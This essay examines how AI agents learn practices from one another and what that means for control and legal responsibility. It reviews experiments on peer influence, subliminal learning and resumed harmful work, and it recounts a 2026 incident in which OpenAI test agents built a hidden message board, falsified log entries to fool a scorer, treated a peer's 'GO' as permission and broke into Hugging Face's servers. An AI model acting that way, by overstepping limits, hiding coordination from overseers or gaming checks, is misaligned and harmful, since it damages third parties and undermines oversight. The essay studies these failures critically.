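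In some games, all three players had the same neutral instructions. In others, the researchers told one player to value cooperation and another to win by any means, including lying, and measured how the third, neutral player changed. The average score of Meta's Llama 3.3 on four antisocial traits rose by about 11 percentage points after the neutral games and by 35 points after the mixed games. DeepSeek V3.2's average rose by about 14 and 23 points respectively. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 became less antisocial in both settings, and OpenAI's gpt-oss barely changed.

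The rise after games among neutral players could come from the competition itself, or from a long transcript that weakens the influence of the original instructions. Only the extra rise in the mixed games is good evidence that the other players' character mattered. It is about 25 points for Llama, 9 for DeepSeek and no more than 2 for the other two models.

Repeating the agent's instructions at every turn made the drift worse in many cases. But those instructions began by telling the agent that it was "a competitive game player", so repeating other instructions may not have the same effect. Reminding the agent of cooperative statements it had agreed with before the game worked much better. All these results come from a questionnaire that the agent answered while the game was still in its context, so they don't show whether it would have treated a hotel differently the next day.

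### Seeding, adoption and recovery

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), researchers at the Chinese company Tencent, studied harmful actions directly in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*. They wanted to explain how many agents could come to follow a practice that almost none would invent, as appeared to happen in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. They borrow from the study of epidemics and separate three processes. In seeding, one agent departs from its instructions without an example to follow. In adoption, a second agent receives the practice and acts on it. In recovery, an affected agent corrects itself, or someone isolates or resets it.

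Seeding becomes more likely as agents perform more tasks. If an agent has a probability p of inventing a harmful shortcut on any one task, the probability that this happens at least once in M independent tasks is 1 − (1 − p)^M. For example, if a booking agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of inventing the room-holding trick on each booking, the chance that at least one agent invents it over 20,000 bookings is about 86%.

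Once an agent has invented a bad practice, the spread depends on how many other agents each affected agent reaches before it recovers, and on the probability that each of those agents adopts the practice. Multiplying the two gives the average number of agents to which each affected agent passes the practice. If an affected agent reaches four others and each has a 20% probability of adopting the practice, that number is 0.8, and the practice dies out after affecting five agents on average, including the first. At 40%, the number is 1.6, and the practice can keep spreading. Making agents less likely to invent bad practices therefore does not affect the spread of a practice that one of them has already invented.

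To measure adoption, Wu and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in areas such as refunds, medical messages and software releases. In each, the agent could finish the work properly or take one prohibited step. They gave each model every task in three versions: as ordinary work, as a direct request to take the prohibited step, and as unfinished work that another model had left just before that step. A log that the agent could not access recorded whether it took the step.

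| Model | Ordinary task | Direct harmful request | Resuming another agent's harmful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Much of the large gap between the first and last columns has little to do with other agents. Qwen did almost anything it was asked, so its 95% is weak evidence of influence from a peer. GLM-5.3's results are better evidence. In seven of the 20 tasks, it refused or failed to do the harm on request but did it when it took over the work, and the reverse never happened.

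Even this may not be social learning in the full sense. The record the agent took over included the original harmful request, so the agent may have treated the step as already ordered by its user. Wu and colleagues list this as one of several possible explanations, which they have not yet tested separately.

Each model also did each task only once per version. With no harm in 20 ordinary tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%. More importantly, the researchers supplied the exposure themselves. Nobody observed an agent invent a practice and spread it to others, so the figures of 40–95% describe adoption after one artificial kind of contact and can't be used to forecast how many agents an outbreak would reach. They don't measure recovery either, and the runs without harm include failed attempts and timeouts as well as refusals.

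### Traits that pass through training data

The experiments described so far left the models themselves unchanged. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues studied distillation, which trains one model on another's output. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their set-up. The researchers told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes enthusiastically named the cat. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a small Qwen model.

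Other researchers have since found subliminal learning in other settings. Schrodi and colleagues reported it in a small Gemma model in 2025. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, had the teacher reword ordinary sentences and trained the student on the reworded versions. The student's preference for the teacher's favourite animal rose by as much as 19 percentage points, even when the sentences expressed dislike of that animal. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student may also pick up traits related to the one the teacher was given.

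Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a cheap training method that adds a small set of adjustable numbers to a model and leaves the rest unchanged. If so, a developer who trains the whole model might not see the effect. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI has withdrawn the training service that Cloud and colleagues used, so outsiders cannot easily settle the question for the original models. That paper uses small open models instead. It compares a student trained on data from a teacher with the trait to one trained on data from a teacher without it, so that any difference between the students must come from the trait.

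If a company bought the booking agent's records to train a cheaper agent, it might delete every booking made under an invented name and assume that the remaining records were safe. The experiments give some reason to doubt that, although passing on a liking for cats is very different from passing on a method of getting round booking limits.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement is probably due to when the studies measured influence. The laboratory studies of conformity, games and unfinished work all tested an agent while the other agents' text was still in its context. Li, Li and Zhou looked at an agent's next 20 posts after it commented on a post. An agent that posts every four hours takes more than three days to write 20 posts, and the post it commented on leaves its context long before then. Influence could be strong while the text is present and mostly gone by the next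 day, in which case both sets of results would be right.

A saved note like the booking agent's would bridge that gap. Moltbook's agents can also save memories, but none of these studies tracked what the agents saved or whether it changed their later work.

The settings also differ in how much information an agent has besides its peers' behaviour. In the conformity experiment, the agent had almost nothing but the list of peers, while an agent on Moltbook also has its owner's instructions, its own persona and a page of unrelated posts. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to that situation, in which agents chose what to endorse from a feed of 48 items in random order. They chose almost entirely from the first few items. Visible likes made a difference only among those items, and many likes had no more effect than a few. On such a site,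 the operator's choice of what to show first may influence agents more than other agents' opinions do. In the hotel example, the operator of the booking board makes that choice.

The studies also measure different things: the subject of a post, a choice between two opinions, answers to a questionnaire, and a prohibited action. Only the last comes close to what the booking agent did. An agent can change its methods without changing the subjects it posts about, or endorse a view in a one-line reply without acting on it.

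Finally, a result for one model is a poor guide to another. The same games made Llama much more antisocial but left gpt-oss almost unchanged. None of the experiments used the most capable models of late 2026. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues found that more advanced models follow the majority more closely, which suggests the problem may grow.

The Tencent test supports the step in the hotel example where an agent may carry out a harmful practice it would hardly ever start by itself. No study has followed the whole sequence, from reading a tip to repeating it for months. Wu and colleagues propose an experiment that would come much closer, by running a population of agents and recording which texts each agent read and what it did next.

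## What it means to lose control of an agent

The booking agent in the hotel example spent a summer reserving rooms under invented names. Nobody at the travel firm had chosen this, but the firm could have switched the agent off at any time, so whether it had lost control depends on the kind of control. Control over an agent includes the ability to foresee what it will do, to direct it, to stop it and to undo its effects. The people responsible for the agent can lose any one of these abilities and keep the other three.

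### Four kinds of control

A chess programmer cannot foresee her program's next move against a strong opponent. But she set its goal, and she can stop it mid-game and undo its moves. She can also foresee that it will make only legal chess moves, and foreseeing the kind of thing a program will do is often enough.

A shop's staff have lost the ability to direct their agent if it drafts a refund offer in reply to every long complaint, no matter how they word its instructions. They still know it will do this, and they can switch it off or delete the drafts before any are sent.

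The owner of another shop instructs her agent to change the prices at midnight. At eleven she realises that she gave it the wrong list, but the only employee with the login is on a plane. She cannot stop the agent from following her instructions, but she can restore the old prices before the shop opens.

A person can't always undo what an agent has done, even when it followed instructions. A sales manager might tell an agent to email a price list to a customer and then remember that the list was confidential. She could have stopped the agent a minute earlier, but she can't make the customer forget the prices.

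In real cases, several kinds of control usually fail together. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), describes an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not put the customer back.

The travel firm in the hotel example did not foresee the false names and had not forbidden them. By the end of the season, it could not give the family back its lost nights. The firm could have stopped the agent at any time, but it did not know what the agent was doing.

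### What each channel of social learning weakens

Every channel weakens foresight, because a firm tests an agent before the agent meets the people and other agents it will learn from. The channels differ in how they affect the other kinds of control.

A tip in the agent's context can also weaken the firm's direction of the agent, because the model may follow the tip where the firm's instructions don't cover the situation, or even where they conflict with it. Stopping the agent is no harder than before, since the tip's influence ends with the task.

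Social learning mainly makes it harder to stop a practice, as distinct from an agent. The travel firm can switch its agent off, but when it switches the agent on again, the agent rereads the saved note and resumes the practice. If the trick circulates as a skill, other firms will have copies of it, and the travel firm has no power to switch off their agents.

Retraining mostly makes it harder to undo what an agent has learned, because a developer that restores an earlier version to remove one lesson may lose other things the model has learned since. A trained habit may also persist when a deployer's instructions forbid it. With distillation, another company can train a cheaper agent on the travel firm's records, and the travel firm can neither stop nor correct that agent.

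A practice that many agents pick up may produce thousands of bookings before anyone checks, although no single booking is harder to cancel, whichever channel the agents learned the practice through.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, in which people used it for years without agreeing on a definition. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions:

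- **Tracking.** The system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts that bear on them.
- **Tracing.** Its conduct can be traced to at least one person, among those who designed or use it, who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for the results.

Neither condition requires a person to approve every step, so an agent could work alone for a week and remain under meaningful control. An employee who approves requests he does not understand has no meaningful control over the agent.

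In the hotel example, tracking fails if the travel firm would have refused to deceive hotels had anyone asked. If the owner would have welcomed the deception, the agent responded to its owner's wishes but not to the family's good reasons for limiting bookings. Tracking probably fails here too, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write of moral reasons, not simply of what the operator wants.

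The knowledge condition for tracing is met if the employee who gave the agent access to the booking board knew that agents sometimes adopt what they read, and that she would have to answer for it. It is not met if she thought of the board as a list of check-in times, unless someone else at the firm understood the risk.

Tracking is close to direction as defined here, and tracing requires some foresight. Neither guarantees that anyone can stop the system or repair the damage. The midnight price change satisfies both conditions, even though the owner could only watch it happen.

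### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a specific weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and meant them to work separately and without internet access.

About 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal service that OpenAI had provided for a different purpose. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted more than 70,000 messages and files left between 8 and 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work at the evaluator METR, and Greenblatt at the research group Redwood Research. They found that about 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI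 models and datasets. These agents ran commands on dozens of its servers and copied private data and code. About 95% of the agents used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public.

The agents were trying to get a better score. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among these. Within hours the agents had worked out the flags using a shortcut. But they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, and they hoped to find out from Hugging Face how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

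### What the agents took from one another

Much of what spread between the agents was information. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face login details that users had left exposed online, and posted them on the board. The next morning it found a way to extract data from the company's servers, and another agent repeated the method and posted it. The share of active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. The mistaken belief about the scorer spread the same way. Some agents got it from the paper that describes the test and passed it on to newcomers.

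The agents also copied one another's methods. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent had falsified entries using a technique that other agents had developed and shared on the board. The falsifications they found were small trials, and the agents wrote about fooling the scorer, not people. OpenAI maintains in its technical report that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, unless its graders and monitors read a different record.

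One harmless practice shows how difficult it is to identify copying. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, and nobody used it. About five hours later a different agent created one because the main list had become too crowded, apparently unaware of the first. Another eight hours or so passed before an agent inspected another's new mailbox, wrote in its reasoning that it would adopt the convention, and made its own. Someone who saw the messages but not the reasoning might have concluded that the second mailbox was copied from the first.

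Some agents treated other agents' messages or actions as permission. One had written that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. After another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first noted that "GO authorization arrived" and continued. A different agent acknowledged that the attack went beyond its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

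### Social learning or the pursuit of a score

Agents mostly set out to cheat on their own initiative. Those with impossible tasks were typically already looking for a way around them when they came across the board. Wijk and colleagues had AI models label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. The labels overlap: 97 agents joined to get the scorer's code or information about it, 89 to get solutions or records of earlier attempts, 25 because another agent had given them an assignment, and 21 to help other agents. The investigators had no time to check the labels in detail.

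The attackers got the target and the means from the board. Few of the 700 would have gone to Hugging Face alone, and fewer still would have got in, so most of them learned socially. Each agent read the board during its own task and so learned through its context. This is a fairly limited kind of social learning, in which an agent that already has a goal learns from others how to reach it. An unknown number of agents dropped their objections after a "GO", or because others were taking part. These agents are stronger evidence that peers influenced what an agent was willing to do.

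Assignments from other agents are closer to planted instructions than to learning. One coordinating agent sent out hundreds of them, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain settings, so the agents may have treated a peer's request as an order.

The agents' own scores do not fully explain their behavior either. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task so that others could learn from the result, and other agents pressed them to do it. However, many of these agents believed they had already forfeited their score.

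Agents were already looking for other agents before the July test. In May an agent in a training run left a note asking whether others had a missing file, and a first message board grew from such notes. OpenAI found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the runs that produced the research model, and that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. This combined social learning with trial and error, because an agent that used another's note sometimes got a better result.

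### What people noticed, and when

OpenAI's two accounts, taken together, give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the first board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or grasp its significance |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
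| 5 July | The service that held the board had failed, and someone had taken it over | They rebuilt the service, which erased the board, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | They contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about OpenAI's own data |
| 19–20 July | An alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems, and the trail led to Hugging Face | They stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

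Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened. By then the attack was over. Many of the agents had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

OpenAI already had programs that read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misconduct. It used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but not on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably too optimistic, since OpenAI improved the monitors after studying this incident. In all the transcripts the investigators searched, only between three and six agents considered telling a human what was happening, and none tried.

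OpenAI never lost the ability to stop its agents. It ended the active tests shortly after investigating the alert of 19 July, although it took until 29 July to find and shut down the last known version of the research model. Stopping the agents' practices was harder. Two days after the rebuilt service came into use without the old board, agents had made a new one by a different method. A later group of agents rediscovered that board after 13 July and took over a system for signing messages that the earlier agents had devised. On 19 July, agents running on a different model used material that other agents had left to regain control of the internal service.

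Direction failed more plainly. The instructions allowed only one way of solving each task, and agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the agents recognised the relevant human reasons but seldom responded to them. But some agents refused to join, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered the email manipulative.

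The tracing condition, which requires one person who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it, is harder to judge. Someone at OpenAI knew about the board in May, and in June others linked it to a cybersecurity test, but the company says this knowledge did not reach the leaders responsible for the response in July. OpenAI ends its piece by urging that AI systems remain under "meaningful human control", but does not define the phrase.

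Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials, and OpenAI rebuilt the systems that its agents had taken over. Neither company can be sure of recovering every copy of the private data, some of which the agents had put in public datasets.

### How much the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They estimate that their data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board in the main week. They could not run the research model themselves, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Their agreement with the company excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate and how well OpenAI responded. A claim against OpenAI would probably depend on these matters.

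The investigators had so much text that they had to rely on AI models to read it, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They caught several errors in its analysis and expect others remain. They acknowledge that they wanted companies to stay willing to admit outsiders and that this influenced how they drafted and redacted, but they stand by their conclusions. The US congressman Greg Casar objected to "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access. His criticism is fair with respect to the excluded questions. But the investigators had far better evidence of what the agents did that week, including the agents' reasoning, than outsiders had about Tay or Grok.

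### The Medicare portal

Three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, the internal agent, running without the usual safeguards, had the task of researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

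OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of past runs. The company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, at an address for tips from the public, and staff first saw the message the next afternoon. *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (Compton, 2026) reports the prime minister's "extreme concern" and OpenAI's statement that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its handling of the response.

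Social learning probably played no part in the break-in. In Information Age's account, one agent working on one task moved from a source that was closed to it to an easier one, as a persistent searcher would. Some doubt remains because agents in other OpenAI runs were using the first message board that same month, and the company's apology mentions several models and several websites. But nothing made public connects the Medicare agent to a message board.

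People can therefore lose the ability to foresee and direct an agent's actions even when it has learned nothing from its peers. At Hugging Face, the board let hundreds of agents pool their discoveries and reach results that the investigators judged no single agent of similar ability would have reached. The board may also have made the misconduct easier to notice. Many agents together overloaded a service and set off alerts, whereas the lone agent in June went unrecorded for up to eight weeks.

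### Lost or given up

Critics reply that OpenAI gave up control of its agents rather than losing it. In a letter dated 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in other states wrote that OpenAI had switched off safeguards and then failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated. According to OpenAI's own later account, its staff also let a test continue in June after seeing the board, restarted testing two days after opening a security incident, and ran the tests without the monitors they used elsewhere.

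SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes roughly 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents left on a dormant German wiki, an episode the company admitted it had not disclosed. According to Nolan (2026), unnamed employees acknowledged they had known about it for weeks.

The reply is convincing about stopping, because OpenAI had that power and, by 27 June, a reason to use it. It is also fairly convincing about direction, because the company had trained the research model for persistence and collaboration and then tested it without its usual protections. OpenAI reports that, in the same test, its normal customer set-up can reduce attempts to break into other systems more than a hundredfold.

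It is less clear what OpenAI foresaw. It had switched off the safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it relied on isolation to contain them. It says it had tested the isolation and that the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. That is a reasonable defence for May but a weaker one for July, when the company knew agents had already taken over the service that the isolation partly depended on. Even then, nobody at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face, so "given up" fits the decisions that made the attack possible better than the attack itself.

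The travel firm also made a choice when it let its agent read the booking board. Unlike OpenAI, it had received no alert and seen no earlier episode from which it might have learned what could happen.

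## Is there a responsibility gap, and could the agent itself fill it?

The travel firm's staff did not know that their agent would start inventing guests. If they were also reasonably careful, it may seem that nobody deserves blame for the family's loss. The best-known argument for this conclusion comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, which appeared in 2004. It has four premises:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
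2. The makers and operators of a machine that keeps learning in use do not have enough control over what it learns to do.
3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. There is nobody else who could be.

It follows that nobody is responsible. Matthias thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face the gap.

Matthias begins with how people divide responsibility for ordinary objects. An operating manual describes what a machine will do, and so passes control of it from the manufacturer to the user. A candle has no manual, but everyone knows how candles behave, so a man who burns down his house with one is responsible, unless the candle explodes, in which case its manufacturer is. Learning upsets this division, because no manual can describe behaviour that the machine has yet to acquire. Matthias imagines an advanced version of Sony's robot pet AIBO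 that learns it can save battery power by galloping, and then runs into a child. Neither the manufacturer nor the parents had programmed or asked it to gallop.

### Responsibility without control

In *Learning robots and human responsibility*, Marino and Tamburrini (2006) agree that nobody can fully predict a learning machine, but they deny that this creates a responsibility gap. In their view, Matthias applies the control requirement too broadly. Moral blame may depend on control, but the law often makes people pay for harm they did not control. Factory owners are liable for damage their workers cause, and producers for some harm to consumers, on the old principle that whoever benefits from an activity should also bear its burdens. In such cases, society mainly has to decide which harms it can accept and who should compensate the people who suffer them.

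The factory owner is a better example of their point than parents are, because even a careful owner may have to pay. Parents, in their account, are liable for damage their child causes when they have failed to educate or supervise the child, which is a fault of their own.

Matthias discusses moral and legal responsibility together and separates them only where he thinks it necessary, which makes it easy to move from "nobody is to blame" to "nobody is liable" without a further argument. He recognises that some accidents are nobody's fault and that society then bears the cost, for instance through taxes or insurance. One of his examples is a NASA technician who loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. But that loss falls on the organisation that sent the vehicle. The family in the hotel example had no say in whether anyone used a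 booking agent, and if nobody compensates them, they bear the whole loss.

### Control over an act and control over a risk

Matthias, like Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, thinks that programmers lose control when software keeps learning in use, and he describes the loss as gradual. An older kind of AI program stores its knowledge as written facts and rules, and people can still read and correct the facts. With a neural network, they can only run tests to infer what it has learned. If the network keeps learning by trial and error, mistakes become a normal part of how it improves.

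One of Matthias's examples is a set of lifts that learn the traffic in an office tower. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, they might learn to wait there. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach a minimum, but it can't predict that one executive will wait half an hour and miss an important meeting. Matthias concludes that the manufacturer is not responsible for that delay. He thinks statistics do not help, because a good average doesn't rule out individual errors. Marino and Tamburrini similarly argue that even with a mathematical guarantee that a program will probably learn a rule almost correctly, its rare mistakes may still be disastrous.

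But a manufacturer that cannot predict a particular mistake may still control the risk of mistakes, because it can decide whether to sell the lifts, where to allow them and what to tell the buyer. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling them without a proper warning, but he calls that "a different point". It may be the most important point for an injured person, who could base a claim on the decision to sell the lift instead of on the particular mistake it made.

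Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman argue in *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (Technology and Society, 2017) that if a responsibility gap ever appears, it will be because people decided to release machines without knowing how they would behave and without arrangements that make someone answer for them, not because the technology is complex. They also warn that engineers often call a machine autonomous when they mean only that it can do a task without help, and that readers may wrongly conclude that people are less responsible for it.

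Matthias replies that society cannot do without learning machines because simpler ones cannot handle tasks such as planetary exploration or automated diagnosis. That may be true of his examples, but it is much less convincing for the travel firm, which could have sold hotel rooms without letting its agent read other firms' tips.

In *Mele's Digital Zygote*, Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025) raise a difficulty for basing responsibility on foreseeable risk. A neural network starts from random numbers, is trained on random batches of data, and ends in one of a huge number of possible states. The developer therefore cannot separate the network's foreseeable outputs from its unforeseeable ones, and would have to answer for all of them or none. They add that human decisions are just as opaque, so the problem is old and technology has created no new gap.

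Their difficulty depends on counting an event as foreseeable only if most people would consider it highly probable. By that standard, a driver who reads her phone at the wheel could not foresee a crash, because most such trips end safely. The more common test is whether she could foresee a real risk of that kind of harm. The travel firm could not have predicted the false names, but it might have realised that an agent told to find good prices could pick up ways around hotels' rules.

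*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) restates Matthias's argument for today's agents because users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack "complete control" of them. That is true, but nobody has complete control of an employee or a dog either. The premise about control is plausible only if it requires sufficient rather than complete control, and blaming someone may require a different degree of control from asking them to pay.

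### What social learning adds

In Matthias's account, the programmer hands over part of the control to the machine's working environment, which may include a great many users. Unlike the robot pet's environment, which is mostly carpets and furniture, the booking agent's also contains other firms' agents, whose owners the travel firm has never met and could not instruct.

*The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Asaro, 2016) compares liability for learning systems with liability for ordinary products. When someone misuses an ordinary product, such as by hitting a person with a hammer, the law can hold the user responsible. A learning system may become unpredictable because of the data it learned from, and there may be nobody legally responsible for that data unless someone tampered with it on purpose. The tip in the hotel example is this kind of data. An agent probably wrote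 it, perhaps without its owner's knowledge, and it harmed nobody until another agent acted on it.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports case studies in which agents acted against their owners, for example by destroying files. The people involved often assumed the owner was responsible, while the agents tried to satisfy competing cues from the people and things around them. The paper concludes that this can lead to outcomes for which no single person can reasonably claim responsibility.

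This strengthens the argument that the travel firm did not control the particular trick. It does much less to show that nobody had enough control, because the firm chose to connect its agent to the board. Similarly, a parent who has left a child unsupervised all summer cannot escape responsibility for the child's bad habits by saying the child learned them from other children.

The travel firm also has an advantage over a parent, because it can read the agent's notes. Matthias himself thinks that people keep considerable control over a program whose knowledge they can inspect and correct. So his argument is fairly weak when an agent learns through saved notes or skills, at least while there are few enough for someone to check. The argument is stronger for retraining and distillation, which leave no notes to read. But a company that trained a cheaper agent on the travel firm's records would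 still have chosen those records and could test the agent before selling it.

### Whether anything is missing

Many of Matthias's critics try to trace the machine's conduct to a person, as the theory of meaningful human control does. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* rejects the idea of a gap altogether. Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) presents Tigard's reasoning as two cases. If people can trace the harm to someone responsible, there is no gap. If they cannot, and the machine is not a suitable target of blame either, then nothing is missing, because the demand to blame somebody was mistaken, as it would be if a storm had caused the harm.

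But unlike a storm, software has an owner who profits from it. If a human clerk had spent the summer inventing guests, the family would have had someone to blame. When the same firm uses software for the same work, they may reasonably feel that it has deprived them of a person to blame, and that they were entitled to one. Tigard answers that responsibility is flexible, and that people can still take measures against designers and users or work on correcting the machine. Søgaard and Stamatiou doubt that repairing a faulty system is enough, because it does not stop developers from releasing unsafe ones.

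Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that there are too many responsible people, not too few. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver deserves no blame, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an explanation and an acknowledgement of his part in it. Kiener calls this being answerable, which he thinks applies to anyone who caused a harm and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. When a self-driving lorry kills someone, engineers, testers, designers and users may all meet both conditions.

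Kiener acknowledges that most philosophers do not recognise this as a form of moral responsibility. It is also harder to say who "caused" a death when fifty people each contributed a little. Still, the idea fits the travel firm well, because the firm sent the false bookings and had a duty not to deceive the hotels, even if its staff took every reasonable precaution. It owes the family an honest account of what happened. The customer probably owes them no such account, because someone who asks for a room has no particular duty to check how an agent finds it.

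### Making the agent liable

Matthias hardly defends his claim that the machine cannot be responsible. In *Find the Gap*, Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant argue that software cannot be responsible because it lacks the moral and emotional experiences that make people vulnerable to blame. They consider it a bigger problem that the people inside large organisations are often not vulnerable to blame either, because they rarely have to face anyone their systems have harmed.

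Software's lack of feelings is a reason not to blame it, but does not settle whether it could be liable in law. Companies have no feelings either, and courts regularly hold them liable. A company is a legal person, which means it can have rights and duties, own property and be sued in its own name. Some lawyers have proposed a similar status for machines.

Wein (1992), in *The Responsibility of Intelligent Artifacts*, argued for a kind of legal person with duties but no rights. He looked to early Roman law, which required the owner of a slave who injured someone to hand the slave over to the injured person. Later law let the owner pay compensation instead. In Wein's view, automation again makes owners answer for property that does the work of a person. The Roman remedy would do little for the family in the hotel example, because the travel firm could hand over its agent and keep an identical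 copy.

### Teubner's three risks

The German legal scholar Gunther Teubner summarised his more detailed proposal in *Digital Personhood?* (2018). He distinguishes three risks from software agents and matches each with a different legal status.

The autonomy risk comes from decisions an agent makes by itself. Teubner would let the law treat such an agent as a representative with limited legal capacity. It could make contracts for the company it works for, and its misconduct would count as a breach of duty, for which the company would have to pay. Vicarious liability requires a wrong by the employee, and software has no legal duties to break, so this change would remove an obstacle. Under Teubner's rule, a court could treat the false names as the agent's breach and order the travel firm to pay the 40,000 euros, even if none of its staff had been careless.

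People and software may also work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions. Teubner calls this the association risk. He would treat the people and the software as a single association and judge their conduct as a whole. In the hotel example, a court would not have to decide how much the firm's employees and the agent each contributed to the loss. The association would still need money to pay for the loss, presumably from the firm.

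The network risk arises when many computer systems interact in ways that make it difficult or impossible to tell which one acted or what caused the harm. Teubner proposes a risk pool, a group of systems that the law makes collectively liable. Suppose agents from 40 firms had copied the trick from one another and the family could not tell whose bookings had emptied its rooms. The firms could each pay 1,000 euros through a pool. This part of the proposal fits social learning best because the family would not have to trace the tip. However, a firm that had kept its agent off the board might have to pay as much as the others, and lawmakers would have to decide who belongs to the pool. Teubner would set the pool's limits according to which risks a group can sensibly manage together.

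He maintains that all three solutions require limited legal personhood, but this is doubtful. A legislature could make a firm liable for its agent's conduct as if an employee had done the same thing, and it could set up a compensation fund without creating a new kind of legal person.

### Electronic persons and the objections to them

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution with recommendations to the European Commission. According to the Parliament's summary, one option was to create a status in the long run under which at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". That status goes further than Teubner's rule for autonomous decisions, under which the company pays. The resolution also discussed a compensation fund for damage that insurance does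 not cover.

An obvious objection is that an agent owns nothing. If the law made the booking agent liable instead of the travel firm, and required the firm to give the agent 10,000 euros, the family could recover at most a quarter of its loss. The law could require insurance for the full amount, but the firm would have to buy it, so it would be simpler to make the firm liable and require it to insure itself.

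Liability also deters harm only if it affects someone who can prevent it. A fine does not deter an agent. A developer could train one to protect its bank balance, but the firm could start a new copy with a new balance. Asaro doubts that anyone could define the boundaries of an agent treated as a legal person. That person might be one running copy of a program or all the copies together, and it is unclear how a court could punish or reform either. A fine on the travel firm, by contrast, gives its managers a reason to read the agent's notes.

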